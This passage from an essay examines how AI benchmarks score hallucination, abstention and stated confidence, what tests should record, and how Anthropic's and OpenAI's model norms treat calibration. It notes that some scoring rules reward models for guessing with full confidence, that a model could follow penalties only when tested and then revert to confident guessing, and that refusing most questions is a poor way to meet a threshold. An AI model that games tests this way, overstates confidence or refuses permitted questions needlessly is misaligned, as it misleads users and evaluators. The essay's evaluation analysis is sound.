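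Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest, at 4 percent. This rate can be much lower than the share of a model's answers that are wrong, because its denominator includes the questions the model declined. For example, a model that gets 10 questions in 100 right and 7 wrong, and declines 83, has a hallucination rate under 8 percent, but about 41 percent of the answers it gives are wrong. A reader deciding whether to believe an unhedged answer needs the second figure.

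Credit for abstaining can also be too small to discourage guessing. *VB* (2026), a test of whether models can tell what is visible in a picture, gives 0.25 points for abstaining, nothing for a wrong answer, and a score equal to the stated confidence for a right one. A model that guessed "true" or "false" at random and stated full confidence would average 0.5, twice the score for abstaining. Because a wrong answer scores zero at any stated confidence, the rule also rewards stating full confidence every time.

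### What a test should record

Research on people suggests several requirements that these benchmarks only partly meet. Praise and doubt from others distort a witness's confidence, so a tester should record a model's first answer, including its hedges, before asking "Are you sure?" The effect of pushback is also worth measuring, but in a separate run.

Evaluators also need to break results down by topic and difficulty. Moon tried a method in which a separate program decided whether to release each answer, based on the model's confidence estimate, corrected against questions with known answers. When he made the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a different set, at a threshold of 0.75, the method scored worse than declining every question. Evaluators should rate each question's difficulty in advance, for instance by how many people or earlier models got it right, not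 by the tested model's own results.

Breaking results down by topic takes a lot of questions. A tester needs 59 unhedged answers on a topic, with no errors, to show with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of a model's unhedged answers on that topic are right. Showing that at least 99 percent are right takes 299, again with no errors. Testing all 42 topics in the original AA-Omniscience to the 99 percent standard would require more than 12,500 answers, over twice as many as the benchmark had questions. A developer could reasonably start with topics where errors are dangerous, such as medicines.

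Every wrong answer from a chatbot has to count as an error. A mistaken witness at a police lineup may pick a filler, whom the police know to be innocent, but a chatbot's user has no such protection. It is harder to decide which replies count as answers. One model in Moon's study often rambled without committing to an answer. A grader that judged the content of each reply counted 20 percent of the model's replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for a phrase such as "I abstain" in the first sentence counted 1 percent.

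A tester could settle such cases by showing readers the replies without the answer key and asking how likely each is to be right. Any reply they put at 90 percent or more would count as unhedged, whatever its wording, and the tester would then check how many of those replies are right. This would also detect overtrust caused by long explanations, which an answer key alone can't do. It costs more than automatic grading, but a few hundred replies per model would be enough to show a large gap between readers' confidence and the replies' accuracy.

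### What developers ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to stay calibrated even when that means contradicting an official scientific or government body. It also counts deliberate vagueness as dishonest when the purpose is to placate people or avoid controversy, so Claude can't meet the standard by hedging everything. Anthropic wants Claude's standards of honesty to be "substantially higher" than many human ones, partly because Claude talks to so many people. But its example, that Claude shouldn't tell white lies, concerns sincerity, so a model could fully meet that standard and still be wrong in one of every five unhedged statements.

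OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more concrete about wording because it gives sample hedges, but Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, call its ranking of outcomes vague. The list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, shows that the February 2025 version made expressing uncertainty only a "guideline". This is OpenAI's term for a default that context can override. The spec ranked avoiding factual errors one level higher.

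Neither company states how likely an answer must be to be correct before its model may give it without a hedge, or whether that figure should be higher for a drug dose than for a film. Neither commits to testing how readers interpret the words. An outsider can therefore point to a single bad answer, like "Sydney", but can't show that a model falls short of the norm overall.

### Arbitrary thresholds and unwelcome hedges

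Choosing a threshold of 90 percent rather than 88 can look arbitrary, but every test sets a threshold. A test that doesn't penalize wrong answers sets it at zero, which hardly anyone would choose for medical advice. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which varies too much between users and tasks for a general test. They propose stating the threshold, so that grading is fair even if someone picked the number at random, and testing at several thresholds. A model that declines the right questions at 50, 75 and 90 percent will probably also do so at 88.

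The objection has more force outside tests, where users rarely mention a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede. A model might follow stated penalties well in tests, then go back to giving confident guesses in ordinary conversation. Testers should therefore also ask questions with no stated rule and score the answers against a threshold chosen for that topic. Choosing the threshold would be a judgement about harm, like setting a speed limit, and people could argue about it openly.

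Users' dislike of hedging is harder to assess, because there is little direct evidence from chatbot users. WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, has language models grade replies out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair one with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer. But these instructions reflect what the designers of one test valued, and users may feel differently. The students who preferred an overconfident financial adviser are better evidence for the objection. But when people in Sah and colleagues' experiment could see for free whether an adviser was right, how sure the adviser sounded made little difference.

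Users would have good reason to complain if a model met a 90 percent threshold by refusing to answer 60 questions in 100, and less reason if it gave its best guess on those 60 and marked each one as a guess. Another remedy is to let users choose the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) sets out to train one model to follow any threshold stated in the prompt, so that a quiz player could ask for 50 percent and a patient for 99. Kalai and colleagues thought in 2025 that one model might be best at every threshold. Other researchers doubt it, arguing that a model of limited size can't learn the right behaviour for every penalty at once.
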